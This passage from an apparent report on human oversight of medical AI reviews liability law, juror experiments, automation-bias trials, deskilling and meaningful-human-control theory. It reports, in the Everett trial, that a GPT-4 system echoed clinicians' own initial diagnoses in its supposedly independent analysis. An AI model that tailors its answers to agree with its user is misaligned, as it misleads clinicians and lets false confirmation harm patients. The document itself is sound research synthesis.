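The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes such claims easier. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The patient has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect in some cases, such as when the manufacturer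 withholds that evidence or the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

To establish a defect, the patient would need to show that the software was less safe than people are entitled to expect, perhaps because it missed large tumours that its instructions implied it would find. A missed cancer doesn't automatically make the software defective, because nobody can expect a screening tool to find every cancer.

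The directive applies whether or not a clinician signed off. If a defect and a radiologist's carelessness both contributed to the harm, the radiologist's part doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. Keeping a human in the loop therefore gives a vendor in Europe less protection than it might hope for, although the vendor can still argue that software meant for expert review was safe enough for that use.

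The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, wants liability to fall on whoever is best placed to know about a risk and prevent it. Under its policy, developers of autonomous clinical AI should accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses, and should carry suitable insurance. The AMA also says that anyone who requires doctors to use an AI system, and so prevents them from reducing its risks, should bear the liability. The AMA has an obvious interest in moving liability away from its members, but the principle is sensible, because a doctor who can't see inside the software or refuse to use it has few ways to make it safer.

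At least one manufacturer has accepted the argument. Digital Diagnostics, which makes the retinal screening software, has said it takes responsibility for the product's diagnostic performance when clinics use it properly, and it carries malpractice insurance. This helps clinics considerably if their staff can't interpret retinal photographs. But the promise doesn't stop a patient from suing the clinic, and "properly" leaves room for dispute over whether a blurred photograph or an unsuitable patient caused the error.

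The later phases of the Utah prescribing pilot are harder to classify. A patient's lawyer could argue that the physician named on a renewal took on a prescriber's duty, and the physician could reply that they never saw the prescription. A contract that settles in advance whether the physician has that duty would protect both patient and physician better than the label "human-on-the-loop".

### What mock jurors thought

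In US malpractice cases a jury often decides whether the doctor was negligent, so it matters how ordinary people react to AI evidence. Researchers at Brown University and elsewhere tested this in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in May 2025. The participants were 1,334 US adults, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*. Each read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer.

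The researchers randomly assigned participants to versions of the case in which the radiologist had no AI, the AI also missed the abnormality, or the AI found it. Two further versions added the AI's error rate. AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post by a company that sells radiology AI, reports that 72.9 percent of participants judged the radiologist liable when the AI had found what the radiologist missed. Participants were less likely to blame a radiologist whose AI had made the same mistake. The lead author, Michael Bernstein, said in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that missing something AI finds could leave radiologists worse off legally than missing it without AI.

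Telling participants about the AI's errors made them more lenient, as AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault* also reports. This is reasonable, since two-thirds of the thyroid tool's flags in the earlier example were false alarms. A juror who knows this can see why a careful doctor might dismiss a flag that would otherwise look like a clear warning.

A follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, tested whether the radiologist's way of working also mattered. The 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a patient's brain bleed, causing irreversible brain damage. The error was the same in every version, but nearly 75 percent thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist had reviewed the scan once, compared with 53 percent when the radiologist had reviewed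 it twice.

Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) notes that the study didn't explore the reasons for the difference. Participants may have seen a second review as a sign of care, which is fair to consider in judging negligence. But a second review takes time, and it helps patients only if radiologists find more that way. Otherwise, a hospital could end up paying for a routine that mainly helps in court.

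These participants read short summaries, whereas a real jury hears expert witnesses and deliberates. Still, the results suggest that jurors in the missed-nodule case would probably judge the radiologist less harshly because the software missed the nodule too. Software that misses the same things as its users therefore gives them some legal protection but does little for patients. Users face more legal risk when the software finds what they miss, and that risk may push them to order tests they think unnecessary.

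### Must a human make the final decision?

Two United Nations agencies have set ethical standards for their member states. In *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2021), the World Health Organization (WHO) says that humans should remain in control of healthcare systems and medical decisions. A supervisor with a usable override could arguably meet this standard, since WHO doesn't require a doctor to approve every output. To counter the diffusion of responsibility, WHO suggests holding everyone involved in developing and deploying a system collectively responsible, without first proving who was at fault.

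UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) is stricter about clinical care. It calls on member states to ensure that humans always make the final decision on diagnosis and treatment, with AI assisting them. Taken literally, this rules out the retinal screening software and the later phases of Utah's acne-prescribing pilot.

Elsewhere the same document accepts that people may choose to cede control to AI in limited contexts, as long as humans keep the ultimate responsibility. Treating the officials' authorisation of the retinal software as the final human decision doesn't reconcile the passages, because the officials decided that a type of test was good enough, not whether a particular patient had a disease. The recommendation isn't binding, and countries that allow autonomous diagnosis have in practice followed its more permissive passage.

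A rule can also require a human to decide without ensuring that the person can decide well. The provider in the room is expected to know the patient and the setting well enough to catch problems. In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, Nicholson Price calls the governance work left to that person a "hefty burden" and cites growing evidence that physicians and other providers are poorly prepared for it. In Price's view, the idea that final responsibility belongs to the physician no longer fits how modern medicine works.

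Price wants policymakers to set performance standards that account for differences between clinicians and between the situations they face. A tool might be safe when a specialist uses it on a quiet morning but unsafe when a trainee uses it alone at night. Under such a standard, the vendor would have to test the tool with both specialists and trainees, or the hospital would have to restrict who may use it.

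This is a better basis for regulation than assuming an ideal reviewer, but someone has to do the testing. A large teaching hospital may have data analysts who can check how a tool performs with its own staff. A rural clinic may be no better equipped to do this than its doctors are, so moving the burden from the doctor to the clinic would not help much there. Regulators and vendors would have to do more of the testing before the software arrived.

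## Can clinicians do what each term assumes?

Price's objection to assuming an ideal reviewer is partly empirical, and researchers can test that part by giving clinicians deliberately wrong advice and counting how often they follow it. Each term assumes a different ability. Human-in-the-loop arrangements need reviewers who notice when the AI is wrong, while human-on-the-loop arrangements need monitors who can still do the work themselves if the software fails. "Human-AI collaboration" suggests that a clinician and an AI will do better together than either would alone.

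The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) writes that the assumption that human review is effective "does not always hold true". Whether it holds depends a lot on how clinicians and the AI divide the work, and people often cite results from one arrangement as evidence about another.

### Do reviewers notice wrong advice?

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. Forty-four physicians each diagnosed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, which they were free to ignore. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers. For one group, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group had an average diagnostic score of 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for the physicians who received sound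 advice throughout.

This trial tested a human in the loop, since the physician made every diagnosis. It had no group working without AI, so it shows that wrong advice is worse than correct advice, but not that it is worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that included this comparison. Correct advice greatly improved their decisions, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were unaided.

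Wrong AI suggestions can mislead radiologists too. In a 2023 experiment, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms along with a category that supposedly came from an AI. Even the most experienced readers chose the right category only about 45 percent of the time when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82 percent when it was right. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects physicians' diagnoses, reports that readers also did much worse when the AI missed a cancer, which is the position the radiologist was in in the missed-nodule case.

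Doctors can find it hard to learn from experience that a system is unreliable. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians an AI that sorted fictitious patients into those who were highly sensitive to a treatment and those who were not. The sorting was wrong, because all the patients were equally sensitive. The physicians saw the result of each treatment, which gave them the evidence to work this out, but they struggled to do so. The finding is also discouraging for human-on-the-loop arrangements, because a supervisor who reviews outcomes afterwards has to learn from results that contradict the software.

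Some evidence is more favourable to clinicians. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes an August 2026 study of skin diagnosis in which people without medical expertise deferred to a language model even when it was wrong, while clinicians caught its errors. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which a chatbot helped to prepare visits to specialists. The researchers could not tell the notes of doctors who had its help from those of doctors who didn't, so the doctors were probably not copying its assessments. This result doesn't show whether they would have noticed a mistake.

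### When the clinician and the AI are both wrong

Clinicians notice wrong advice most easily when it contradicts what they already think. In Rosenbacke's *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), eleven physicians made a total of 330 diagnoses of recurrent ear infections in children, first alone, then with an AI's diagnosis, and finally with an explanation of that diagnosis. More than two-thirds of the errors were "false confirmation", in which the physician and the AI agree on the wrong answer. In these cases, the physicians seemed to trust the AI blindly and didn't look for more information.

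Eleven physicians are too few to establish how common the problem is. Rosenbacke therefore reanalysed a larger experiment, in which 109 clinicians decided whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles and then saw an AI's answer with an explanation. *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors* (Wies, Hauser and Brinker, 2024), from the team behind the experiment, gives the full counts on which the table is based.

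| | Diagnoses | Clinician right at first | Clinician right after seeing the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 1,212 | 853 (70%) | 994 (82%) |
| AI wrong | 296 | 146 (49%) | 101 (34%) |
| All | 1,508 | 999 (66%) | 1,095 (73%) |

The AI's advice led clinicians to drop a correct diagnosis in 64 of the 146 cases where they had been right and the AI was wrong. The clinicians still improved overall, because the AI was right about four times in five.

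The clinician and the AI were both wrong at first in 150 cases, and the clinician stayed wrong in 131 of them. Those 131 cases were about a third of the 413 final errors, so false confirmation was common here but made up a much smaller share of errors than among the ear infections. The share will vary with how often a particular AI is wrong and whether it tends to be wrong on the same cases as its users.

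These clinicians formed a view before they saw the AI's answer, as Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement requires, but their errors still weren't independent of the AI's. If they had been, the clinician and the AI would both have been wrong in about 100 cases. They were both wrong in 150, presumably because some lesions are hard for clinicians and AI alike.

Under the rule, a clinician can go ahead whenever the AI agrees. That would have happened in 1,003 cases, and the shared diagnosis would have been wrong in 150 of them (15 percent). Clinicians alone were wrong 34 percent of the time, so agreement was good evidence, but 15 percent is still a high error rate for a decision about cancer. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *AI and XAI Second Opinion*, accept AI as a second opinion but want physicians to decide first and to be more alert to the possibility that they and the AI are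 both wrong.

Expertise offered little protection. Wies and colleagues report that the 15 most accurate clinicians made 26 errors alone and 38 after seeing the AI's answers, while the 20 least accurate went from 145 errors to 99. Chance may explain part of both changes, because people selected for unusually good or bad scores tend to score closer to the average the next time. But an AI that is right 80 percent of the time can help someone who is right 47 percent of the time more than someone who is right 87 percent of the time.

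### Do clinicians and AI do better together?

*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* describes a "fundamental theorem" of informatics, that a human and a computer together will outperform either alone, and notes that recent results contradict it. Charles Friedman originally claimed only, in 2009, that a person with a good information resource does better than the same person without one. This weaker claim fits most of the positive results that Strong and colleagues counted, but it is much harder for a person and a computer together to outperform the computer alone.

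*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from medicine and other fields. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Pairing them improved results where humans had outperformed the AI and worsened results where the AI had outperformed humans (Medical Economics, *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?*, 2026). The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so few involved anything like current language models.

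Later trials in medicine show a similar pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), physicians diagnosed written cases with or without access to GPT-4. Access made no significant difference to their performance, although the model alone did far better than either group.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 clinicians the same kind of cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate. In this trial, which Scaraggi and colleagues describe, the AI gave its analysis either before or after the clinician and then compared the two analyses, and the clinician made the final decision. The table adds the melanoma experiment for comparison.

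| Study | What the clinician did | Clinician alone | Clinician with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | Consulted a chatbot as they wished | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI second | Answered, then saw the AI's analysis | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | Saw the AI's analysis, then answered | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Wies and colleagues | Diagnosed, then saw the AI's answer | 66% | 73% | 80% |

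The AI alone scored highest in every row. Clinicians did better with its help in the melanoma experiment and in Everett and colleagues' trial, but Goh and colleagues found no significant improvement. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI's lead over the clinicians who used it was not statistically significant, so those clinicians may have done as well as the AI alone. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (2025), an analysis of 52 clinical studies, found that AI can improve clinicians' performance but that the two together rarely do better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Evidence on language models is still thin. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found ten eligible studies but could combine only two to estimate the effect on diagnostic accuracy. The estimate was too imprecise to show whether AI improved or reduced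 accuracy.

Human involvement can make a good system less accurate, as it did in the melanoma cases. The clinicians' final diagnoses were right in 101 cases where the AI was wrong, but wrong in 218 where it was right, so they got 117 fewer diagnoses right than the AI did alone.

In general, a reviewer improves on an AI only if they correct more errors than they introduce. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *s* the share of its correct answers that the reviewer spoils. Review raises accuracy if

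(1 − *a*) × *c* > *a* × *s*.

The melanoma clinicians reviewed an AI that was right 80 percent of the time. They corrected 34 percent of its errors but changed 18 percent of its correct answers to wrong ones, so review added about 7 percentage points to accuracy and removed about 14. As AI improves, it gets harder for review to raise accuracy. If an AI is right 99 percent of the time and a reviewer corrects half of its errors, review raises accuracy only if the reviewer spoils fewer than about one in 200 correct answers.

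The calculation treats all errors as equally bad. A pharmacist who stops one fatal overdose and wrongly delays ten prescriptions for acne cream has lowered the system's accuracy but has probably done more good than harm. The calculation also values a person only as a source of correct answers and leaves out the other reasons for involving one.

In an August 2026 essay in *JAMA*, Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors predict that AI working alone could be ready for some clinical work by 2030. They write that humans who are in or on the loop to correct its errors are "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance", but acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases. Two of the co-authors have a financial stake in AI. According to Medical Economics, Neal Khosla runs the AI company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

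Their claim also goes beyond what the trials in the table tested. In those trials, clinicians received advice and then decided; none supervised software that was already acting. A supervisor who can only veto has fewer chances to spoil a correct answer, so the results may not apply to human-on-the-loop arrangements.

*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* is more cautious. It notes that many participants in such studies had never used advanced generative AI, and calls for research with patients in working clinics. It treats retraining clinicians, giving them different work and replacing them as open possibilities. Retraining could help, but the Pakistani trial suggests that 20 hours is not enough.

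### Combining judgements without review

People and AI can still know different things, even if clinicians often fail to benefit from the difference. A team led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development compared doctors' diagnoses for more than 2,100 written cases with those of five AI models, then combined the answers to simulate groups. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* (2025) reports that mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only AI models, and that a doctor often knew the answer when the AI models failed.

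In this study, the doctors and the AI all worked independently, and a formula combined their answers. Because the doctors never saw the AI's answers, they couldn't defer to them or wrongly overrule them. The study is good evidence that humans and AI make different mistakes, but it provides little evidence about what happens when a tired doctor reads an AI's draft.

In a conversation, the clinician can also influence the AI. Everett and colleagues found that all three of a clinician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent analysis in 48 percent of sampled cases when the clinician went first, compared with 3 percent when the AI did. The AI seems to have adapted its answer to what the clinician had written. A doctor who asks such a system for a second opinion may get back a version of their own, which makes false confirmation more likely.

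Having clinicians judge before they see the AI's output may also make them less accurate on some tasks. In Everett and colleagues' trial, overall scores did not differ significantly between clinicians who judged first and those who saw the AI's analysis first, but the second group did better on the final diagnosis and next steps. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* also found larger benefits when clinicians looked at the case and the AI's output together. One would expect these results if the AI is usually more accurate than the clinicians, since relying on it would raise their average score. A high average can therefore hide a reviewer who would miss the AI's mistakes.

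### Do monitors keep their skill?

The best-known evidence that clinicians lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination, and it works well in trials. In a trial of 685 patients that Sánchez describes, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8 percent of patients with AI and 40.4 percent without it.

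In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced AI for routine use and the three months after. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

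Deskilling is a plausible explanation, since doctors who get used to a box appearing around each growth may search less actively without one. But the study compared two periods without randomly assigning doctors to use AI, so something else may have changed in between. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in about 25 percent of patients even with the AI on, which is below the earlier rate without it. Unless AI made the doctors worse even while they were using it, the patients or the working conditions had probably changed too. Sánchez treats the result as a signal from a single study, which doesn't establish how large or lasting any deskilling effect is.

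The doctors in the colonoscopy study held the instrument, searched the bowel and made every decision, with AI as an assistant. People cite the study as a warning about clinicians who monitor AI, but a nurse who watches software adjust insulin drips gets far less practice than these doctors did. That nurse could lose skill faster, as older research on automation suggests. The colonoscopy study didn't test this, and it can't show whether regular practice without AI would prevent the decline in skill.

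### How checking may wear out

Reviewers can also get worse at checking without losing any medical skill. Atiku and Olakotan (2026), in *Evaluating Fiscal Credibility Through the Lens of Durability*, studied health workers' Reddit posts about AI that drafts clinical notes from conversations with patients. The arrangement is human-in-the-loop because a clinician checks and signs each note. From 2,645 passages posted in 2024 and 2025, they selected 39 that described experience after the tools had become routine.

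Atiku and Olakotan suggest that clinicians have a limited "verification budget", meaning the mental effort they can put into checking the software. A drafting tool saves time at first, but managers may fill that time with more patients. One clinician described a job where staff were given AI tools and expected to see at least 21 patients a day. Once the vendor's support team leaves, staff also spend time repairing templates and copying text between systems. These demands leave clinicians with less attention for checking.

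This differs from automation bias, because many of these people trusted the software too little, if anything. One called its output "untrustworthy garbage". Distrust made them check more intensively, and Atiku and Olakotan think clinicians can't sustain the growing effort. Wang and colleagues report factual error rates of roughly 26 to 36 percent for documentation that people produced with language models, even though its overall quality improved. Omissions are especially hard to catch. To notice that a note leaves out a patient's chest pain, the doctor has to remember the patient mentioning it, perhaps several hours and a dozen patients later.

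The study describes a mechanism but does not measure it. Atiku and Olakotan say they can't identify when checking stops working or tell whether checking while tired led to unsafe notes. The posts were anonymous and came from only five discussions, and people with complaints are more likely to post. Finding out when checking stops working would probably take a test with planted errors that ran for many months.

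### Breast screening in Sweden

The strongest evidence that an arrangement can work comes from MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of breast screening in about 106,000 women. Its final results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the other group, AI software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, on the riskier mammograms, marks around suspicious areas.

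A radiologist read every mammogram, so each result had a human in the loop. The software alone decided whether a second radiologist would look, much like the hypothetical triage system for chest X-rays. Unlike in that example, the software's scores and marks also helped the radiologists, who found more cancers with fewer readings.

According to Sánchez's summary of the trial's three main publications, radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and did 44 percent fewer readings. In both groups, radiologists correctly cleared 98.5 percent of healthy women.

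Some cancers found at screening might never have caused harm, so finding more of them isn't enough to show a benefit. The final analysis therefore counted interval cancers, which are found between screenings and were often missed at the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that AI-supported reading was no worse. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so the effect of AI-supported reading on them is unknown.

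The trial supports replacing two readers with one for most mammograms when the software has scored them. It doesn't support releasing a mammogram that no radiologist has read. It also provides no evidence about radiologists who sign AI-drafted reports, because the Swedish radiologists interpreted the images themselves.

### An AI that checks clinicians in Kenya

Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, tested a tool that reverses the usual roles by having AI check the clinician's work. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI on the tool, AI Consult. The clinician examines the patient and writes up the visit as usual. At certain points, the tool reads the record and shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for an optional comment or red for a possible safety problem. The clinician has to look at a red alert before continuing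 but is free to reject it.

The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, by clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians reviewed the records of a sample of visits and found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Patients' recovery did not clearly differ between the two groups. The reviewers worked from written records, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from better notes, and OpenAI had an interest in a good result.

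At first, the tool made little difference to how often visits ended with a red alert unresolved. After Penda had colleagues coach clinicians and tracked how they used the tool, the share of visits ending this way fell to about 20 percent, compared with about 40 percent for clinicians who couldn't see the alerts. Clinicians with the tool also began to trigger fewer red alerts, which suggests that they were learning from it. The AI seems to have improved clinicians' habits while it was on, but the study didn't test whether the improvement would last without it.

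### Is poor review a design problem?

These two successes and the two trials with GPT-4 support the reply that clinicians fail at review mainly because hospitals and developers give them a badly designed job. Everett and colleagues used the same written cases and scoring as Goh and colleagues, and in both trials clinicians without AI scored about 75 percent. Unstructured access to a chatbot brought no significant gain in Goh's trial, while the structured exchange in Everett's added 7 to 10 percentage points. Since the AI by itself did about equally well in both trials, the better results probably came from the way clinicians worked with it.

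The experiments may also make clinicians look worse than they are. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, point out that most studies reduce a clinician's work to accepting or rejecting a single answer. In practice, a doctor who wrongly suspects cancer because of an AI may order a test and discover the mistake. They also argue that an AI can serve as an assistant, a colleague, a reference manual or an alarm, and that researchers shouldn't expect results for one role to hold for another. On the other hand, experiments may make clinicians look better than they are, because participants know they are being watched and rarely have many patients waiting.

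Better design also has limits. In the melanoma experiment, clinicians rejected the AI's correct answer in 170 of 359 cases when they saw only the answer, and in 160 when they also saw an explanation, according to Wies and colleagues. The explanations were meant to earn justified trust, but they made little difference. Even with Everett and colleagues' better design, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8 percent of cases after the clinician saw the AI's analysis. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments found it hard to learn from clear evidence that the AI was wrong. Whatever the interface, a reviewer of very accurate software will approve hundreds of correct outputs for each error, and so can reasonably expect the next one to be correct.

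The Swedish and Kenyan arrangements avoided much of this difficulty by giving clinicians a task other than checking. The Swedish radiologists read the mammograms, and the Kenyan clinicians examined the patients and made the first decision. The reply is therefore persuasive where the clinician still does the main task, but much weaker for what hospitals often mean by "human in the loop", in which the software produces a finished answer and a busy clinician approves it. A radiologist who starts from a draft that mentions no nodule, with 72 seconds to read the scan, is more like the readers in Dratsch's experiment than those in Sweden. Vendors who cite the Swedish trial to support this workflow are using evidence about a different task.

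## What do critics propose instead of a human in the loop?

If busy clinicians often miss errors in a finished draft, hospitals can help them check it better or make other people responsible for its safety. Two critical articles in leading medical journals in 2026 lean towards the second option.

In *The BMJ* in May, Toro-Tobon and colleagues argued that "clinician in the loop" shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. The arrangement works only if doctors can care for patients and also reliably detect errors in complex software. The group considers that assumption fragile because clinicians already work at the limits of their time and attention.

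The problem is worse when nobody has checked the software before it reaches the clinician. Regulators treat diagnostic AI in radiology as a medical device, so the radiologist is the last of several safeguards. But hospitals often develop their own risk scores for emergency departments, and doctors in primary care often use general-purpose chatbots. Much of this software is unregulated, so the clinician may be the only safeguard.

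The BMJ article somewhat overstates how far officials rely on clinicians. It lists the European Union among the bodies that recommend clinicians approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them, but the EU AI Act also permits supervisors who step in afterwards. The objection still applies to those supervisors because they also have to notice errors.

In *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, a legal expert makes the same complaint, comparing reliance on the clinician to a football team that sends off everyone except the goalkeeper. The obvious remedy is to share responsibility more widely. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* proposes that developers define what a tool is for, document its limitations and validate updates. Hospitals would test it locally, train staff, monitor it and respond to incidents, while clinicians would interpret its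 output for the individual patient. *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* adds governance committees, regular audits and design methods that fit software to the way people work.

*Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports that Nicholson Price wants policymakers to give clinicians a smaller part in oversight. According to Michigan Law, he thinks they are often "unavailable, ineffective, or both" as overseers.

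In the missed-nodule case, a committee that audited only the software might have found nothing wrong. To find the danger, it would have had to measure how often radiologists miss nodules when they start from a draft and have 72 seconds per scan.

### Harms that no single reviewer can see

In June, Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues published *Who's really in the loop?*, a viewpoint in *The Lancet*. They argue that human-in-the-loop oversight reassures people more than it protects them, because time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often turn review into cursory approval. This fits the experiments in which clinicians followed wrong advice. Pakenham-Walsh (2026), who coordinates the global health network HIFA, circulated the viewpoint's summary and called its case compelling.

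More time would not solve every problem they describe. AI can spread existing inequities very widely, and some harms fall mainly on people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. Suppose a tool misses 10 percent of heart attacks in general but 25 percent of those in older Black women. A doctor who treats four such women for heart attacks in a year should expect the tool to miss one, compared with 0.4 if it worked as well for them as it does in general. Nobody could recognise a pattern in a single case, however carefully they read each output, so someone has to count errors across many doctors' patients.

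Abulibdeh and colleagues would treat the AI's output as one contribution to clinical deliberation, give communities governance bodies that can suspend harmful systems, and move liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools. They draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who argued that people who take part in processes that produce injustice share responsibility for changing them, even if none of them deserves blame.

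Treating the AI as one voice would help a radiologist with 72 seconds the least, because deliberation takes time. A community body could act on the heart-attack pattern if the hospital gave it error rates for small groups of patients. The body would also have to consider the people the tool helps, since suspending it might mean doctors miss more heart attacks overall.

Moving liability to hospitals could change their reading schedules. If a hospital had to pay when its schedule or software caused a missed cancer, even without proof of negligence, it would have a financial reason to weigh the savings from faster reading against the cost of missed cancers.

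### Meaningful human control

Some philosophers would keep the human but require that person to have "meaningful" control, not just be present. According to *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, this demand came out of the debate over weapons, after many writers concluded that a human in or on the loop may be unable to supervise the system effectively. These writers often didn't say what makes control meaningful.

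*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the best-known answer. It starts from a theory of responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it could respond to reasons and was their own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see an excellent reason to go outside and help a stranger but be unable to do it, so their behaviour doesn't respond to that reason. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin chose that method, so the process is their own and they can't blame the coin.

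Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend both requirements to systems made up of people and machines. Their **tracking condition** requires the whole system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that matter. They borrow the idea of tracking from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which asks what would have happened if the facts had been different. For a chest scan, tracking the facts means roughly that:

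- if the scan showed a suspicious nodule, the system would report one;
- if the scan showed no suspicious nodule, the system would not report one.

This must hold reliably enough for the purpose and in varied circumstances. In one of their examples, a program seems to distinguish wolves from huskies perfectly, but it has learned to detect snow in the background instead of differences between the animals. It would call a husky in the snow a wolf. Software that reads scans could fail in the same way if it had learned to recognise one hospital's scanner.

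The **tracing condition** requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be able to understand what it can do and how it may affect people. That person must also be able to understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. Responsibility can rest on a choice made before the harm. For example, a drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely at the moment of a crash, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving.

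### A signature on an unread report

Suppose a radiologist approves every draft without time to read it. The radiologist would approve a draft even if it were wrong, so the approval doesn't depend on the scan. The system might still track nodules if the software is very good, because the condition allows it to respond to the reasons of other people, such as its designers. But the radiologist adds nothing, so even if the woman's persistent cough gave the radiologist a reason to look harder, it would never affect the report.

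The tracing condition can fail too. The radiologist may know that patients will hold them responsible, but not know which nodules the software misses. The vendor's engineers may know which nodules it misses, but assume that the radiologist will catch them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same pattern in warfare, where programmers understand a weapon's limits and commanders accept responsibility for using it, but nobody does both. The hospital's software would then be outside meaningful human control, even though the radiologist signs every report.

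The hospital could meet the tracing condition without changing the radiologist's workday if the head of radiology learned the software's error rate and accepted having to answer for a schedule that leaves drafts unread. An advantage of the theory is that it can identify a responsible person far from the screen. But the example also shows that meeting the theory's conditions guarantees little for patients. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals, as when a hospital knowingly accepts more missed cancers to save money.

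Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that operators also have a duty to check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, as a pilot should before relying on an aircraft's automatic systems. Designers have a duty to make this check possible. The radiologist should therefore ask, before accepting the job, how much time there will be for each scan and what the software tends to miss. The vendor should make information about what the software misses easy to find.

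Some clinicians have time to read an output but still lack control. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026), in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, discuss NarxCare, American software that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids. It reportedly treats long journeys to a doctor or pharmacy as a warning sign, although people in rural areas often have to travel far. In one study they cite, a fifth of the patients it flagged for apparently going from doctor to doctor had cancer.

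Doctors may be formally allowed to prescribe despite a high score, but they risk liability and even their licence if they do. The patient's explanation and the doctor's judgement may therefore change nothing, so tracking fails. Giving the doctor another ten minutes would not help much while the penalties remain. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio call part of the problem epistemic injustice, meaning that people don't get the credibility they deserve as sources of knowledge. They acknowledge that what patients say may matter less in radiology, where most of the evidence is in the image.

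### How health researchers use the term

*Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?* (Hille, Hummel and Braun, 2023) reviewed 42 health-related publications from 2016 to 2021 and found no robust concept of meaningful human control for health. Twenty-eight of the publications discussed it in only one or two paragraphs. Writers who discussed its conditions agreed that tracking and tracing are central, but only eight publications mentioned them. Of the 168 passages analysed, 124 did not state a purpose for such control.

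Passages that named someone to exercise control usually named clinicians (25 times), and much less often patients (five) or designers (four). Hardly anyone said who should check whether the control was real, and government authorities came up in that role only twice.

Hille and colleagues therefore divide the work into enabling, enacting and evaluating control. A vendor can enable control by making a draft easy to reject, and a radiologist enacts it by rejecting a bad one. Someone else can evaluate it, for example by testing the radiologist with planted errors.

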